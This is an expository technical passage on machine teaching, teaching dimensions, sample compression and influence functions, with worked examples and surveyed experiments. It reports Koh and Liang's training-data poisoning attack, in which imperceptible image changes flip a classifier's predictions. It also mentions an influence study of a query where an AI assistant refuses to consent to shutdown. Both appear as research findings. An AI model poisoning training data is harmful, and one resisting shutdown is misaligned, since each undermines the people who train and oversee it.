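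No-clash teaching needs only two examples. To teach the concept {1,2}, the teacher shows that points 3 and 4 have the label 0. The concept {5,1} also fits these labels, but to teach {5,1} the teacher would have shown points 2 and 3 as 0, which contradicts {1,2}. The learner can therefore conclude that the teacher means {1,2}. For a three-point concept such as {1,2,4}, the teacher shows points 2 and 4 as 1, and the same pattern works around the whole ring.

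No preference order can reproduce this. The learner would have to prefer {1,2} to {5,1}, {5,1} to {4,5}, and so on around the ring until it preferred {2,3} to {1,2}. These preferences form a cycle, which a preference order can't contain.

Doliwa and colleagues proved that Warmuth's class is the smallest in which the recursive teaching dimension exceeds the VC dimension. They combined n separate copies of it to get a class with a VC dimension of 2n and a recursive teaching dimension of 3n, so the gap can be arbitrarily large. They also found many classes with no gap, including all those with a VC dimension of 1.

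Nobody yet knows whether the recursive teaching dimension is always at most a fixed multiple of the VC dimension, d. Warmuth's class shows that the multiple must be at least 1.5. The best general bound, by Hu, Wu, Li and Wang, is quadratic, O(d²), and Cai and colleagues still cite it in November 2026. *Efficient Algorithms for Learning and Compressing Monophonic Halfspaces in Graphs* (2025) describes a linear bound as a conjecture and adds another family of classes that supports it.

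For no-clash teaching, researchers hope to show that the dimension never exceeds the VC dimension, which would be a stronger bound. In March 2026, Liu and Li announced a proof for all finite classes in *The No-Clash Teaching Dimension is Bounded by VC Dimension*. The proof relies on a lemma that every finite class of VC dimension d has d labelled examples that fit exactly one concept. Warmuth's class is a counterexample to the lemma, since its VC dimension is 2 and no two labelled examples fit exactly one concept. The proof therefore fails as it stands, but the theorem may still be true, and it holds for Warmuth's class.

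In October, Khazaliya and Kuske still called the question open, but they settled it for one family. In this family, the inputs are the points of a network that can be drawn without crossing lines, and each concept consists of a point and its direct neighbours. Two examples per concept are always enough, where the previous bound was five. If the teacher may show only inputs with the label 1, the number rises to four. When the class contains only some of these neighbourhoods, deciding whether one example per concept is enough is NP-complete.

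### Compressing a sample

A teacher chooses examples to convey a given concept, whereas sample compression starts from a set of labelled examples and keeps as few as possible while still allowing all the labels to be recovered. If the concepts are upright rectangles in the plane, four examples are enough. The compressor keeps the leftmost, rightmost, highest and lowest examples with the label 1, and the smallest rectangle around them labels the whole sample correctly.

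Compressing a sample is harder than teaching in that the examples must come from the sample, but easier in that the reconstructed rule may be wrong outside it. The two problems are nearly the same for maximum classes, which contain as many concepts as their VC dimension permits. Doliwa and colleagues showed that any recursive teaching plan for such a class gives a compression scheme, provided that no two concepts are taught with the same set of inputs.

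Littlestone and Warmuth asked in 1986 whether every class has a compression scheme whose size depends only on its VC dimension d. Floyd and Warmuth later conjectured that a number of examples proportional to d would be enough. In 2016, Moran and Yehudayoff proved the first bound that depends only on d, which is exponential in d.

In November 2026 Cai and colleagues proved that O(d² log² d) examples, together with O(d log² d) extra bits, are always enough. An AI system running on Google's Gemini 4 Carbon model found the proof autonomously. The scheme puts all the concepts in a fixed order before it sees any data. It keeps most of its examples without labels and uses them to group concepts that would label them the same way. The concept that comes first in the fixed order represents its group. A smaller number of labelled examples determine how much weight each representative gets, and a weighted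 majority vote of the representatives reproduces the labels of the full sample.

This result is about growth rates, and the constants in its proof are so large that even for d = 2 the bound is billions of examples. The vote may also produce a rule outside the original class, which a teacher whose target is in the class could not accept. Chernikov (2026) proved in *Proper sample compression schemes for VC classes* that a scheme can always return a member of the class, but the bound is again exponential in d.

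The linear conjecture remains open, as Chernikov confirms. Some classes require at least d examples, and nobody has found a class that requires more than d labelled examples. Floyd and Warmuth suggested enlarging each class to a maximum class and compressing that, but Chase and colleagues showed that the enlarged class sometimes needs an exponentially larger VC dimension. Liu and Li's argument contains an error, and even without it the argument wouldn't help resolve the conjecture, because it compresses only samples that include every possible input.

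### Learners that misjudge examples

All these counts are for a learner that can tell without error whether a concept fits an example. In the experiment described earlier, Telle and colleagues found that GPT-5-nano could not always tell whether one number divides another. In their theory, each pair of concept and example has its own probability of a mistake, and the teacher tries to make the learner likely to end up with a concept close to the target.

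A naive learner discards a concept as soon as it appears to conflict with an example, so one mistake can eliminate the target for good. A prudent learner instead counts how many examples each concept appears to fit and picks the one with the highest count.

Suppose two concepts disagree on both of two available examples. The learner misjudges the first example 10% of the time and the second 20% of the time, whichever concept it is checking. If the teacher shows only one example, the learner succeeds if it accepts the target and rejects its rival. The probability of this is 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 with the first example and 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64 with the second. If the teacher shows both, the prudent learner succeeds with probability 0.8928.

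The naive learner does worse with both examples than with the better one alone. The target passes both checks with probability 0.72, and the rival fails at least one with probability 0.98, so the learner succeeds with probability of about 0.71. Telle and colleagues proved that adding an example never lowers the prudent learner's chance of success if the error rates are below one half and don't depend on the concept.

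Telle and colleagues also gave GPT-5-nano a harder task, in which it had to combine two numbers, one divisible by the target and one not. The model failed more often, and its error rates on single checks predicted the failures less well. On the original task with one number, when the example was the number that the fewest concepts would appear to fit, the model answered wrongly at most 2% of the time for each of the five divisors. They used a weak model because stronger ones make almost no mistakes on this task, so the result is little guide to how often current models would need examples chosen this carefully.

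### What the refuted hypothesis leaves behind

Telle and colleagues had used the Exponential Time Hypothesis to prove that no algorithm for finding the smallest teaching set among m examples could bring the exponent of its running time down to a vanishing fraction of m. The refutation of the hypothesis, described earlier, undid that lower bound. Using a stronger version of the hypothesis, they also proved that no algorithm could run in time 1.99ᵐ, or with any other base below 2. They derived both bounds from the Hitting Set problem, which here means choosing the fewest examples that together contradict every wrong concept.

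The stronger version of the hypothesis is also false. *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH* (Brunner, Demaine and colleagues, 2026) reports that the new algorithms take time 2 to the power O(n log log n / √log n) on logic formulas with n variables and clauses of any fixed length, so the proof of the second bound fails too. The separate proof that the exponent must grow with the size of the teaching set still holds, because it depends on neither hypothesis.

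The new algorithms don't carry over to teaching in general, because a wrong concept may conflict with any number of examples, which corresponds to clauses of unlimited length. Brunner and colleagues note that the hardness of such formulas is still open. Restricted cases do become easier, and *Monotone Local Search with Sample-Dependent Running Times* (2026) lists k-Set Cover, a restricted form of set cover, among the problems that now have subexponential algorithms.

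Most of the first lower bound also holds under a different assumption. Molter (2026), in *Running-Time Lower Bounds under FPT ≠ W[1]*, starts from the widely held belief that finding k mutually connected points in a network unavoidably gets harder as k grows. This implies that no algorithm for formulas with unlimited clauses has a running time whose exponent is a vanishing fraction of n, given a technical condition on how fast the fraction shrinks. A formula with n variables turns into a Hitting Set problem with 2n items, one for each variable being true and one for each being false. Under Molter's assumption, no algorithm can therefore find the smallest teaching set in time 2 to the power m/log m, even with an extra factor polynomial in the input size. This argument does not recover the bound for 1.99ᵐ.

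In *A Note on Hardness of Computing Recursive Teaching Dimension*, Manurangsi (2023) used the Exponential Time Hypothesis to show that computing the recursive teaching dimension takes n^Ω(log n) time, which matches exhaustive search. That proof also no longer rules out a faster method.

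## Influence functions: estimating what one more example does

Finding the best teaching set is often NP-hard, and even checking one proposed set requires training the learner on it. Influence functions avoid that training run by estimating its result from derivatives of the loss at the trained parameters.

### From outliers to neural networks

One bad observation can move some estimates much further than others. The numbers 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 have a mean and median of 3. Adding 100 raises the mean to about 19 and the median to 3.5. Adding 1,000 instead raises the mean to about 169, but the median is still 3.5.

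In *The Influence Curve and Its Role in Robust Estimation*, Hampel (1974) treated an estimate as a function of the whole distribution of the data and studied "essentially the first derivative" of that function. The derivative is large at values where a little extra weight changes the estimate a lot.

*Detection of Influential Observation in Linear Regression* (Cook, 1977) introduced a measure of how much each data point contributes to a least-squares fit. It combines the point's residual (the error left after fitting) with the variances of the residuals and predictions. According to Hammoudeh and Lowd, several earlier methods had treated the point with the largest residual as the most likely outlier. *Residuals and Influence in Regression* (Cook and Weisberg, 1982) proved that this can pick the wrong point if outliers don't arise in the way those methods assumed.

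These statisticians worked on small problems, such as one with 24 data points and 10 parameters. Most machine learning did not use the technique because it needs second derivatives, which take a lot of computation, and assumes a smooth, convex loss. Koh and Liang reduced the computation enough to use the technique on larger models and tested what happens when the assumptions fail.

### Deriving the formula

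Let J(θ) be the learner's total training loss, including any penalty, and let θ̂ be the parameters that minimise it. Now give an example z a small extra weight ε. The learner minimises

J(θ) + εL(z, θ)

where L(z, θ) is the loss on z. Call the new minimum θ(ε). Setting ε to 1 adds one ordinary copy of the example, and setting it to −1 removes a copy that is already there.

The gradient is zero at the new minimum:

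∇J(θ(ε)) + ε∇L(z, θ(ε)) = 0

This equation rarely has a solution in closed form. But when ε is small, θ(ε) is close to θ̂, so we can write Δ for the difference between them and approximate each gradient by a straight line around θ̂:

∇J(θ̂) + HΔ + ε∇L(z, θ̂) + ε∇²L(z, θ̂)Δ ≈ 0

Here H is the Hessian of J at θ̂. The first term is zero because θ̂ is a minimum. The last term contains both ε and Δ, which are both small, so their product is negligible. What remains is HΔ ≈ −ε∇L(z, θ̂), and therefore

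Δ ≈ −εH⁻¹∇L(z, θ̂)

H⁻¹ is the inverse of the Hessian. For a single parameter, it is 1/H. Dividing the change in the parameters by ε gives −H⁻¹∇L(z, θ̂), the influence of the example z on the parameters.

In the running example, the learner is at θ = 1 with a Hessian of 10, and the teacher considers adding (2,9). The gradient of the loss on that point is (2 − 9) × 2 = −14, so the estimated change in θ is 14/10 = 1.4. The true change is 1.0, from θ = 1 to θ = 2.

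The exact formula with weight ε is θ(ε) = (10 + 18ε)/(10 + 4ε). Its slope at ε = 0 is 1.4, but the curve flattens as ε grows, so at ε = 0.1 the estimated change is 0.14 and the true change is 0.135.

The error comes from the term we dropped. Adding (2,9) raises the Hessian from 10 to 14, but the formula still divides by 10. Dividing 14 by the new Hessian gives the correct change, 1.0. The example (1,2) has a gradient of only −1 and raises the Hessian only to 11, so the estimate of 0.1 is much closer to the true change, 0.091.

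Dividing by the updated Hessian is equivalent to taking one Newton step on the new loss. *Rescaled Influence Functions* (Rubinstein and Hopkins, 2025) uses this to correct the estimated effect of removing an example. In models such as ridge and logistic regression, the correction multiplies the usual estimate by 1/(1 − h), where h, the example's leverage, measures how much of the Hessian comes from that example.

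The example (2,3) contributes 4 of the Hessian's 10. The usual estimate of the change from removing it is −0.2. Multiplying by 1/(1 − 0.4) gives −0.333, which exactly matches retraining. For this learner, the uncorrected formula always overestimates the effect of adding an example and underestimates the effect of removing one.

The correction matters most when a learner has many parameters and few examples, because each example then accounts for more of the Hessian. Rubinstein and Hopkins added a mislabelled picture to the training set of a classifier that distinguishes trucks from cars, then estimated the effect of removing it. The usual estimates were too small, and the corrected ones came much closer to the results of retraining.

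### From parameters to behaviour

A teacher who cares about behaviour can choose any quantity Q that depends smoothly on the parameters. By the chain rule, the influence of an example on Q is

−∇Q(θ̂)ᵀH⁻¹∇L(z, θ̂)

The ᵀ means that we multiply the two lists of numbers entry by entry and add up the products, which gives the influence score. Koh and Liang mostly used the loss on a test example as Q. *IF-CPS* (2026) adds three other choices of Q designed for software that controls physical machines.

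Suppose the teacher wants a prediction of 6 at x = 3 and measures the error as ½(3θ − 6)². At θ = 1 the error is 4.5 and its gradient is −9. The estimated change in error from adding (1,2) is therefore −9 × 0.1 = −0.9, while the actual change is −0.78. For (2,9) the estimate is −12.6, which is impossible because the error starts at 4.5 and cannot fall below zero.

The gradient in the formula, ∇L, measures how sensitive the example's loss is to changes in the parameters. It is zero when the model already fits the example perfectly and large when it fits the example badly, so outliers tend to have high scores.

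The inverse Hessian converts that pull into a movement. Suppose the existing data give a model's two parameters curvatures of 100 and 1. A pull of strength 1 on each moves the first parameter by 0.01 and the second by 1, because the data barely constrain the second. ∇Q then picks out the part of the movement that matters to the teacher. An example can move the parameters a long way and still score zero if the movement leaves Q unchanged.

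Koh and Liang tested whether the formula needs all its parts by leaving some out. They trained logistic regression to tell handwritten 1s from 7s and scored the training images for their effect on one test image of a 7. When they ignored how well the model already fitted each training image, many images that had almost no effect got high scores. Without the inverse Hessian, every 7 appeared helpful and every 1 harmful, because pixel values are never negative. The full formula showed that many of the 7s were harmful, which a search for the most similar training images would have missed.

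### Differences in scale and sign

Koh and Liang average the loss over the n training examples instead of summing it, so a whole example has a weight of 1/n. Averaging over the three original examples reduces the Hessian to 10/3 and raises the influence of (2,9) to 4.2. Multiplying 4.2 by the example's weight of 1/3 gives 1.4 again. *Better Hessians Matter* (2025) also averages, but writes the extra weight as ε/N, where N is the number of examples, so ε = 1 again means a whole example.

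Confusing the sign of the score is a more serious mistake. Koh and Liang define the score as the change in test loss when an example gains weight, so helpful examples have negative scores. *Under the Influence* (Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues, 2026) defines it as the change when the example is removed, so helpful examples have positive scores. For (2,3) and the test error above, the score is −1.8 under the first convention and +1.8 under the second. A teacher who picks the highest-scoring examples under the wrong convention will choose the most harmful ones.

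Han, Wallace and Tsvetkov (2020), in *Explaining Black Box Predictions and Unveiling Data Artifacts through Influence Functions*, also give supporting examples positive scores, but they measure support for whatever the model predicted, so an example can score highly for supporting a wrong prediction.

### What the formula assumes

The derivation requires θ̂ to be a minimum, so that ∇J(θ̂) = 0, and the loss to have second derivatives and an invertible Hessian. The Hessian is invertible if it is positive definite, meaning that the loss curves upwards in every direction.

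Without a penalty, a model that predicts y = (a + b)x does not meet this condition. Raising a and lowering b by the same amount leaves every prediction unchanged, so the loss is flat in that direction and the formula would have to divide by zero.

The influence formula doesn't require a convex loss. *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution* (2025) explains that if the Hessian is invertible at a local minimum, a small enough change in the training examples' weights leaves exactly one minimum nearby. The formula describes how that minimum moves, but it can't predict whether a new training run would end at a different one.

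When the Hessian has flat or downward-curving directions, Koh and Liang add a constant to its diagonal, a step they call damping. This has the same effect as a stronger squared penalty on the parameters.

They also considered training that stops early, where a Newton step combines the example's effect with the progress that training would have made anyway. If the one-parameter learner stopped at θ = 0.875, further training on the old data would add 0.125 whichever example the teacher was considering, so to a first approximation this doesn't affect how the examples rank.

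Losses with sharp corners need a different remedy. The second derivative of the SVM loss from the previous section, max(0, 1 − yθx), is zero on either side of its corner, so it doesn't indicate how close an example is to the corner. Koh and Liang found that the formula greatly overestimated the effects of removing examples from an SVM. They then kept the trained SVM but calculated its influence scores with a slightly rounded version of the loss. The correlation between predicted and actual changes was 0.95, and still 0.91 with a much rounder version.

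Sindlinger and colleagues note that neural networks usually violate the assumptions, and in large networks the estimates can fail badly.

### From explaining a model to choosing its data

Koh and Liang built their method to explain a trained model's predictions by finding which training examples led to them. But all the formula needs from an example is the gradient of the loss on it, which a teacher can also compute for an example the learner has never seen. A teacher can therefore select examples by expressing the target as a quantity Q, scoring each candidate example by how far it should move Q in the right direction, and taking those with the highest scores.

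For the pool in the section on machine teaching, the estimated and actual changes in θ are:

| Candidate | Estimated change | Actual change |
|---|---|---|
| (1,5) | 0.40 | 0.36 |
| (1,6) | 0.50 | 0.45 |
| (2,7) | 1.00 | 0.71 |
| (2,8) | 1.20 | 0.86 |

The estimates rank these examples correctly, although their sizes are off. With other examples, the ranking can also be wrong. If the pool also contained (3,5), its estimate would be 0.60, which would rank it above (1,6). Adding it would raise θ by only 0.32, less than (1,6) would, because its larger input adds 9 to the Hessian.

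The rule's great advantage is speed. The estimated effect of a set is the sum of the estimates for its members, so, as Rubinstein and Hopkins point out, the set of a given size with the largest predicted effect consists of the examples with the highest scores. The teacher only has to sort the examples by score instead of searching through all possible subsets.

Sorting finds the examples that move θ the most, but the teacher may want a smaller change. The top two candidates, (2,8) and (2,7), take θ to 2.22, past the target of 2. The pair that reaches 2 exactly is (1,6) and (2,7). A teacher can reduce the risk of overshooting by adding a few examples at a time, retraining, and recalculating the scores.

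Han and colleagues tested the ranking on BERT, an early language model. They trained it on two tasks, judging whether a sentence expresses a positive opinion and judging whether one sentence follows from another. For each test input, they removed the 10% of training examples with the most positive scores and retrained the model. Its confidence in its original prediction fell by an average of 6.0% on the first task and 11.6% on the second. Removing a random 10% lowered confidence by 1.7% on the first task and raised it by 0.1% on the second.

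The scores were much less useful for finding examples that opposed a prediction. Removing the 10% of examples with the most negative scores raised confidence by only 0.2% and 2.0%, and the 0.2% change was smaller than its margin of error.

### Estimating the effect of a rewrite

Rewriting an example is equivalent to removing the old version, z, and adding the new one, z′. Its estimated effect on the parameters is therefore the difference between two influences:

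−H⁻¹(∇L(z′, θ̂) − ∇L(z, θ̂))

Changing the label of (2,1) from 1 to 6 changes the gradient from 2 to −8. The estimated change in θ is 10/10 = 1, which is exactly right because changing a label in ridge regression does not change the Hessian. The estimate is less accurate when the input changes. For example, replacing (2,1) with (1,1) has an estimated effect of 0.2 and a true effect of 0.29.

The formula applies even when no intermediate version of the example exists, as when a teacher replaces one word with another. It requires only a gradual shift of weight from the old version to the new one, not a gradual change in content.

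When the input can vary continuously, as the brightness of a pixel roughly can, the teacher can also work out which small change to it would help most. To do this, the teacher needs the rate at which the example's gradient changes with each part of the input. For (2,1), the gradient rises by 3 for each unit increase in x, so raising x by 0.1 should change θ by −0.3/10 = −0.03, close to the true change of −0.0298. For an image, the same calculation shows whether to brighten or darken each pixel.

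### Computing the scores

The Hessian of a model with a million parameters has a trillion entries. For n examples and p parameters, building and inverting the matrix takes on the order of np² + p³ operations. That is far too many for a neural network, so Koh and Liang avoid building the matrix.

Only the example's own gradient, ∇L, varies in the influence score. The other factor, s = H⁻¹∇Q, is the same for every candidate, so the teacher computes it once and then scores each candidate as −sᵀ∇L. In the running example, s = −9/10 = −0.9, and the score of (2,9) is 0.9 × (−14) = −12.6, as before.

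Finding s means solving Hs = ∇Q. Methods for doing this need only Hessian-vector products, Hv, where v is a given list of numbers. Hv is the rate at which the gradient changes as the parameters move in the direction v. Comparing the gradients at two nearby points gives an approximation of Hv, and a method Pearlmutter published in 1994 computes it exactly in about the time it takes to compute a gradient.

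One way to find s is to minimize the bowl-shaped function ½tᵀHt − ∇Qᵀt over t. The conjugate gradient method does this step by step, choosing each direction so that it doesn't undo the progress of earlier steps. It needs at most p steps for an exact answer, and far fewer usually give a good approximation, but every step goes through all the training data.

Stochastic estimation avoids those full passes. It starts with v and repeatedly replaces its current estimate t with v + (I − H)t, where I is the identity matrix, which leaves any list of numbers unchanged. If H is the single number 0.5 and v is 1, the estimates are 1, 1.5, 1.75 and 1.875, approaching the answer of 2. The estimates converge only if H is small enough, so one may have to scale the loss down first. Each step is fast because it uses the Hessian of one randomly chosen example in place of the full H. These single-example Hessians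 equal H on average, and averaging several runs reduces the noise.

Koh and Liang tried this on logistic regression with 55,000 images of handwritten digits. Ten runs of 5,000 steps gave accurate estimates, and a single run was noisier but still identified the most influential images. The method was still slow for language models. Han and colleagues needed about ten minutes on one graphics processor to score 10,000 training examples for a single test input, even with eight of BERT's twelve layers frozen.

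### The experiments of 2017

The most direct test of influence scores is to remove an example, retrain, and compare the result with the prediction. Koh and Liang did this for the digit classifier. They chose a test image that it got wrong, then removed each of the 500 training images with the most influence on that image in turn and retrained each time. The predicted and actual changes in the test loss matched closely, as theory suggests they should for a convex loss and a large dataset.

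They then tried a small convolutional neural network with 2,616 parameters. Its training had not converged after 500,000 steps, and its Hessian needed damping. For the 100 most influential images, the correlation between predicted and actual changes was still 0.86. But after removing each image, they continued training from the existing parameters for 30,000 steps instead of starting again. This tests whether the formula predicts how a particular solution changes, but gives less evidence about a fresh training run, which might find another solution.

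Other experiments used the scores to find faults in data. In one, Koh and Liang trained logistic regression to predict which diabetic patients a hospital would readmit. The original data contained 24 children, 3 of whom were readmitted. They deleted 20 of the children who were not, so that 3 of the remaining 4 were readmissions, and the model then misclassified many children in the test set. For one of these mistakes, the four remaining children were 30 to 40 times as influential as any other patient. The fault was much harder to spot from the model's parameters, because 14 of the 127 features had larger coefficients than the one marking a patient as a child.

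Koh and Liang reversed the labels of a random 10% of 4,147 training emails for a spam detector. They scored each email by its influence on its own loss, which estimates how much worse the model would do on that email if it hadn't trained on it. This requires no test data. They then simulated a person checking the emails in order of this score and correcting any wrong labels. For the same number of checks, this repaired the dataset better than checking the emails with the highest loss or checking at random.

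In another experiment, Koh and Liang used influence functions to look for changes to the training data that would make a model misclassify a particular test image. The model was an Inception image network trained to tell dogs from fish on 1,800 images, with every layer frozen except the last. It classified 591 of 600 test images correctly. For each of the 591, they calculated which way to shift each pixel of a training image to raise the loss on the test image, made a small shift, retrained the last layer, and repeated this up to 100 times. They kept the changes so small that the altered image had the same 8-bit pixel values as the original.

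Altering one training image was enough to reverse the prediction for 335 of the 591 test images (57%). Altering two was enough for 77%, and altering ten was enough for all but one. Each test image was targeted separately, with its own altered training set. In another attempt, on 30 photographs of the same dog, altering one training image reversed 16 predictions at once.

For continuous data, this attack is equivalent to the method that Mei and Zhu derived from optimality conditions. The attack worked best on ambiguous training images, such as one that showed both a dog and a fish, because the network fitted them poorly and so their gradients were large. The changes to the images were invisible to the eye, but they greatly altered the features that the frozen layers passed to the last one, so a defender might detect them there. Koh and Liang expected the attack to become harder with more training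 data, because the altered images work by pushing the model in directions that the other examples barely constrain.

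## Where influence estimates fail: neural networks and groups of examples

The influence formula describes how the minimum reached by a fully trained model moves when a single example gains a little weight. This suits ridge regression and other small models with a penalty. But neural networks usually have many minima and aren't trained long enough to reach one. A teacher also usually wants to add a whole set of examples at full weight.

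### Fragile estimates in deep networks

Basu, Pope and Feizi (2020), in *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile*, compared influence scores with the results of retraining for networks of increasing size. They began with a network of five hidden units that classified iris flowers. Because it was so small, they could invert the Hessian exactly, so any error came from the formula, not the computation.

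With weight decay, a squared penalty like the one in ridge regression, the rank correlation between the network's influence scores and the true effects was 0.97, where 1 means the same ordering of examples. Without weight decay, the Hessian had no inverse and needed damping, and the correlation fell to 0.51. Widening the network from 8 units to 50 lowered the correlation from 0.82 to 0.56. Deeper networks also did worse. Their loss has sharper curvature, which probably makes a straight-line approximation inaccurate sooner.

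Basu and colleagues then tested a small convolutional network like Koh and Liang's. With weight decay, the influence scores were accurate for the 100 most influential training images but much less accurate for images at the 30th percentile. This matters little to a teacher who only takes examples from the top of the list. However, accuracy also depended on the test image, with rank correlations ranging from 0.38 to 0.92.

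For ResNet-50, a much larger network, the correlation on handwritten digits was only 0.24 even among the 40 top-scoring images. On small colour photographs it was 0.46. Weight decay did not reliably help, because several networks had more accurate scores on the photographs without it.

### Which assumptions do the damage

In *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022) divided the gap between influence estimates and the results of retraining into five parts, each with its own cause.

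One reason influence estimates fail is that the loss can have many minima. Suppose a learner without a penalty starts at θ = 0, trains on (1,2) alone and reaches θ = 2. If the teacher removes the example, no data are left and every θ is a minimum. Continued training leaves the learner at 2, while a fresh start leaves it at 0. The influence formula is closer to continued training than to a fresh start.

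Damping also changes the estimate, because it in effect penalises any move away from the current parameters. In the earlier model with curvatures of 100 and 1, damping of 1 changes the two parameters' estimated movements from 0.01 and 1 to 0.0099 and 0.5. The estimate barely changes for the parameter that the data constrain tightly, but halves for the one that they hardly constrain.

If a learner stopped training early, further training would move its parameters even without a new example. The learner that stopped at θ = 0.875, for instance, reaches 1.091 when (1,2) is added and training is finished. Only 0.091 of that 0.216 change is due to the new example, and the other 0.125 comes from finishing the training.

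The remaining causes are the straight-line approximation, which put the effect of (2,9) at 1.4 instead of 1.0, and errors in solving for the inverse Hessian.

Bae and colleagues measured all five errors on tasks that included regression, image classification and a two-layer language model. For each task, they deleted 20 random examples, one at a time. Damping, unfinished training and the choice of minimum accounted for most of the gap in every neural network. In most of them, the other two errors were at least ten times smaller. Unfinished training was the largest cause in the language model, whose training they had stopped early to prevent overfitting.

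In logistic regression with a penalty, all five parts of the error were small. The effect of a neural network's depth and width is less settled. Bae and colleagues found that depth had no strong effect and that the error from the linear approximation shrank as networks became wider. Basu and colleagues had earlier found that influence scores were less accurate in deeper and wider networks.

### What the estimate tracks instead

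If the three main causes are differences in what one is trying to predict, the influence estimate may still be accurate for another quantity. Bae and colleagues identified that quantity and named it the proximal Bregman response function (PBRF). It gives the parameters a trained model would move to if it responded to one example while keeping its other predictions and its parameters close to their current values.

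For squared error and an added example z, the PBRF minimises

½Σ(θx − θₛx)² + L(z, θ) + ½λ(θ − θₛ)²

where θₛ is the parameter at which training stopped and λ is the damping. The first term replaces each old label with the model's current prediction, so the old data no longer pull the model anywhere new. For other losses, a Bregman divergence, which measures distance between predictions in a way that fits the loss, takes the place of the squared difference.

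With θₛ = 0.875, λ = 1 and the new example (1,2), the minimum is at 0.977, a change of 0.102. The influence estimate from the same starting point is 1.125/10, or about 0.113, which is close to the PBRF's change and far from the 0.216 that further training would produce.

Bae and colleagues found the same pattern in five networks that classify handwritten digits. They correlated the influence estimates of changes in test loss with the changes from each kind of retraining:

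| Network | Training from scratch | Continued training | PBRF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multilayer perceptron | −0.55 | 0.22 | 0.98 |
| LeNet | −0.19 | 0.32 | 0.93 |
| AlexNet | −0.16 | 0.51 | 0.99 |
| VGG13 | 0.45 | −0.28 | 0.98 |
| ResNet-20 | 0.09 | 0.02 | 0.81 |

These correlations come from deleting random examples, most of which probably have little effect, so the test is harsher than one on the most influential examples. The estimates also matched the PBRF less well in rank order than in size, with a rank correlation of only 0.52 for LeNet.

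The PBRF is enough for some purposes, such as finding mislabelled examples. For choosing data, its value depends on how the learner will be trained. Training for a few steps from the existing parameters resembles the PBRF, because the parameters change little. If the learner will train from scratch, a high influence score is much weaker evidence that the example will help.

### When retraining is noisy

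Differences between training runs can be larger than the effect of one example. Basu and colleagues encountered this problem on ImageNet, a collection of 1.2 million photographs. They chose two test photographs at random and took the 50 training photographs scored as most influential. They then trained the finished network for two more passes through the data, leaving out one of the 50 each time. The correlation between the influence scores and the measured effects was below 0.15 for both test photographs.

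They then trained for two more passes with all the data. This extra training alone lowered the loss on one test photograph by 0.679 and raised it on the other by 0.066. Low correlations here are weak evidence about the scores because the measured effects were unreliable. Basu and colleagues suggested measuring the effects of groups of examples, which are larger.

Averaging over many runs also reduces the noise, but slowly. Suppose that removing an example changes the test loss by 0.01, and that the loss varies between identical runs with a standard deviation of 0.1. It takes about 800 runs with the example and 800 without it to make the effect twice its standard error. Fixing the random starting point and the order of the data, as Ilyas and Engstrom did, avoids this noise, but the result then applies only to that particular run.

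### Approximating the curvature of a language model

Retraining and inverting the Hessian are even less practical for language models, so researchers approximate the Hessian. The approximations differ in how much of the curvature they keep.

The simplest approximation, which Sindlinger and colleagues call GradSim, ignores curvature and scores an example by how closely its gradient matches the direction of the target quantity's gradient. It is fast, but it treats parameters that the data constrain tightly the same as those they barely constrain.

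Chang and colleagues introduced TrackStar in 2025. It first compresses each gradient into a much shorter list of numbers by random projection, which roughly preserves the similarities between gradients. It then estimates the loss's curvature from the average products of the compressed gradients' entries. This estimate can be a poor substitute for the Hessian. If a model fitted every training example perfectly, all the gradients would be zero, but the loss would still curve.

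Kronecker-factored approximate curvature (K-FAC) starts from the Gauss–Newton matrix, which is computed by treating the network's outputs as linear functions of the parameters near their current values. For the usual losses, this matrix never has negative curvature, so damping makes it invertible. In ridge regression, where the outputs are linear in the parameters, it equals the Hessian.

K-FAC then simplifies by ignoring interactions between layers and, within each layer, treating the inputs as independent of the gradients at the outputs. For a layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs, it replaces a matrix of a trillion entries with two of a million entries each, one for the inputs and one for the output gradients, and inverts those separately.

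The independence assumption can be badly wrong. Take a layer with one weight and two training examples, with squared inputs of 1 and 9 and squared output gradients of 9 and 1. The product is 9 for each example, so the correct average is 9, but K-FAC multiplies the two averages and gets 5 × 5 = 25. The eigenvalue-corrected version, EK-FAC, keeps K-FAC's directions but remeasures the curvature along each one. This example has only one direction, so EK-FAC recovers the correct value of 9.

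### Influence in models of up to 52 billion parameters

*Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (Grosse, Bae and colleagues, 2023) applied EK-FAC to four language models with 810 million to 52 billion parameters. The largest models in earlier influence studies had about 300 million.

Grosse and colleagues could compute the curvature factors once and reuse them for every query, meaning a model output whose influences they wanted to find. Stochastic estimation, the method Koh and Liang used, has to start again for each query. To save more time, Grosse and colleagues compressed the query gradients so that hundreds fitted in memory, and compared each training gradient with all of them at once.

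Retraining was impractical, so the scores were tested against the PBRF instead, on small networks and on the 810-million-parameter model. EK-FAC was as accurate as stochastic estimation and orders of magnitude faster. Gradient similarity without a curvature correction was less accurate. This test shows that the approximation works, but not how well the PBRF predicts the result of a new training run.

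Judging by the scores, larger models seemed to generalise more abstractly. One query was a conversation in which an AI assistant refuses to consent to being shut down. For the 810-million-parameter model, the top-scoring training passages shared words with the query, such as "continue" and "existing", but had little to do with its meaning. For the largest model, the top passage came from a novel in which a spaceship's computer pleads with its crew to stay, and the next described a man struggling to survive in a desert.

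Influence also depended on word order. A passage scored highly only if phrases related to the prompt came before phrases related to the response, and reversing the order reduced its influence almost to zero. A teacher who wants a model to continue A with B would therefore do better to look for texts where A comes before B.

Grosse and colleagues found that the influence on a typical output was spread over many training passages, although the highest scores followed a power law, with a few passages far more influential than most. They searched only part of the training data, so they may have missed more influential passages. They also expected their method to miss large reorganisations inside a network during training, because it describes only small changes around the finished model.

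They computed influence only for the multilayer perceptron layers, which process each token separately, and left out the attention layers, which combine information across tokens. The choice of layers can change how the examples rank. Vitel and Chhabra (2025, *First is Not Really Better Than Last*) added faulty examples to the training data of language models with up to seven billion parameters. They scored the examples using different layers, removed the 30% that appeared least helpful, and retrained. Scores from the middle attention layers identified harmful examples better than scores from the first layers, which earlier work had recommended. Combining the layers by rank or by vote often worked better than averaging their scores, because a few very large values can dominate an average.

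### Checking the scores against a split corpus

A training passage about spaceships may look relevant to a question about shutdown even if it taught the model nothing about shutdown. Sindlinger and colleagues tested relevance more strictly in November 2026. They picked a property and trained two models, one on the full corpus and one on the corpus without the sentences their filters found to have that property. They kept only the test questions that the first model got right and the second got wrong. The removed sentences probably mattered for these questions, so a useful score should rank those sentences highly.

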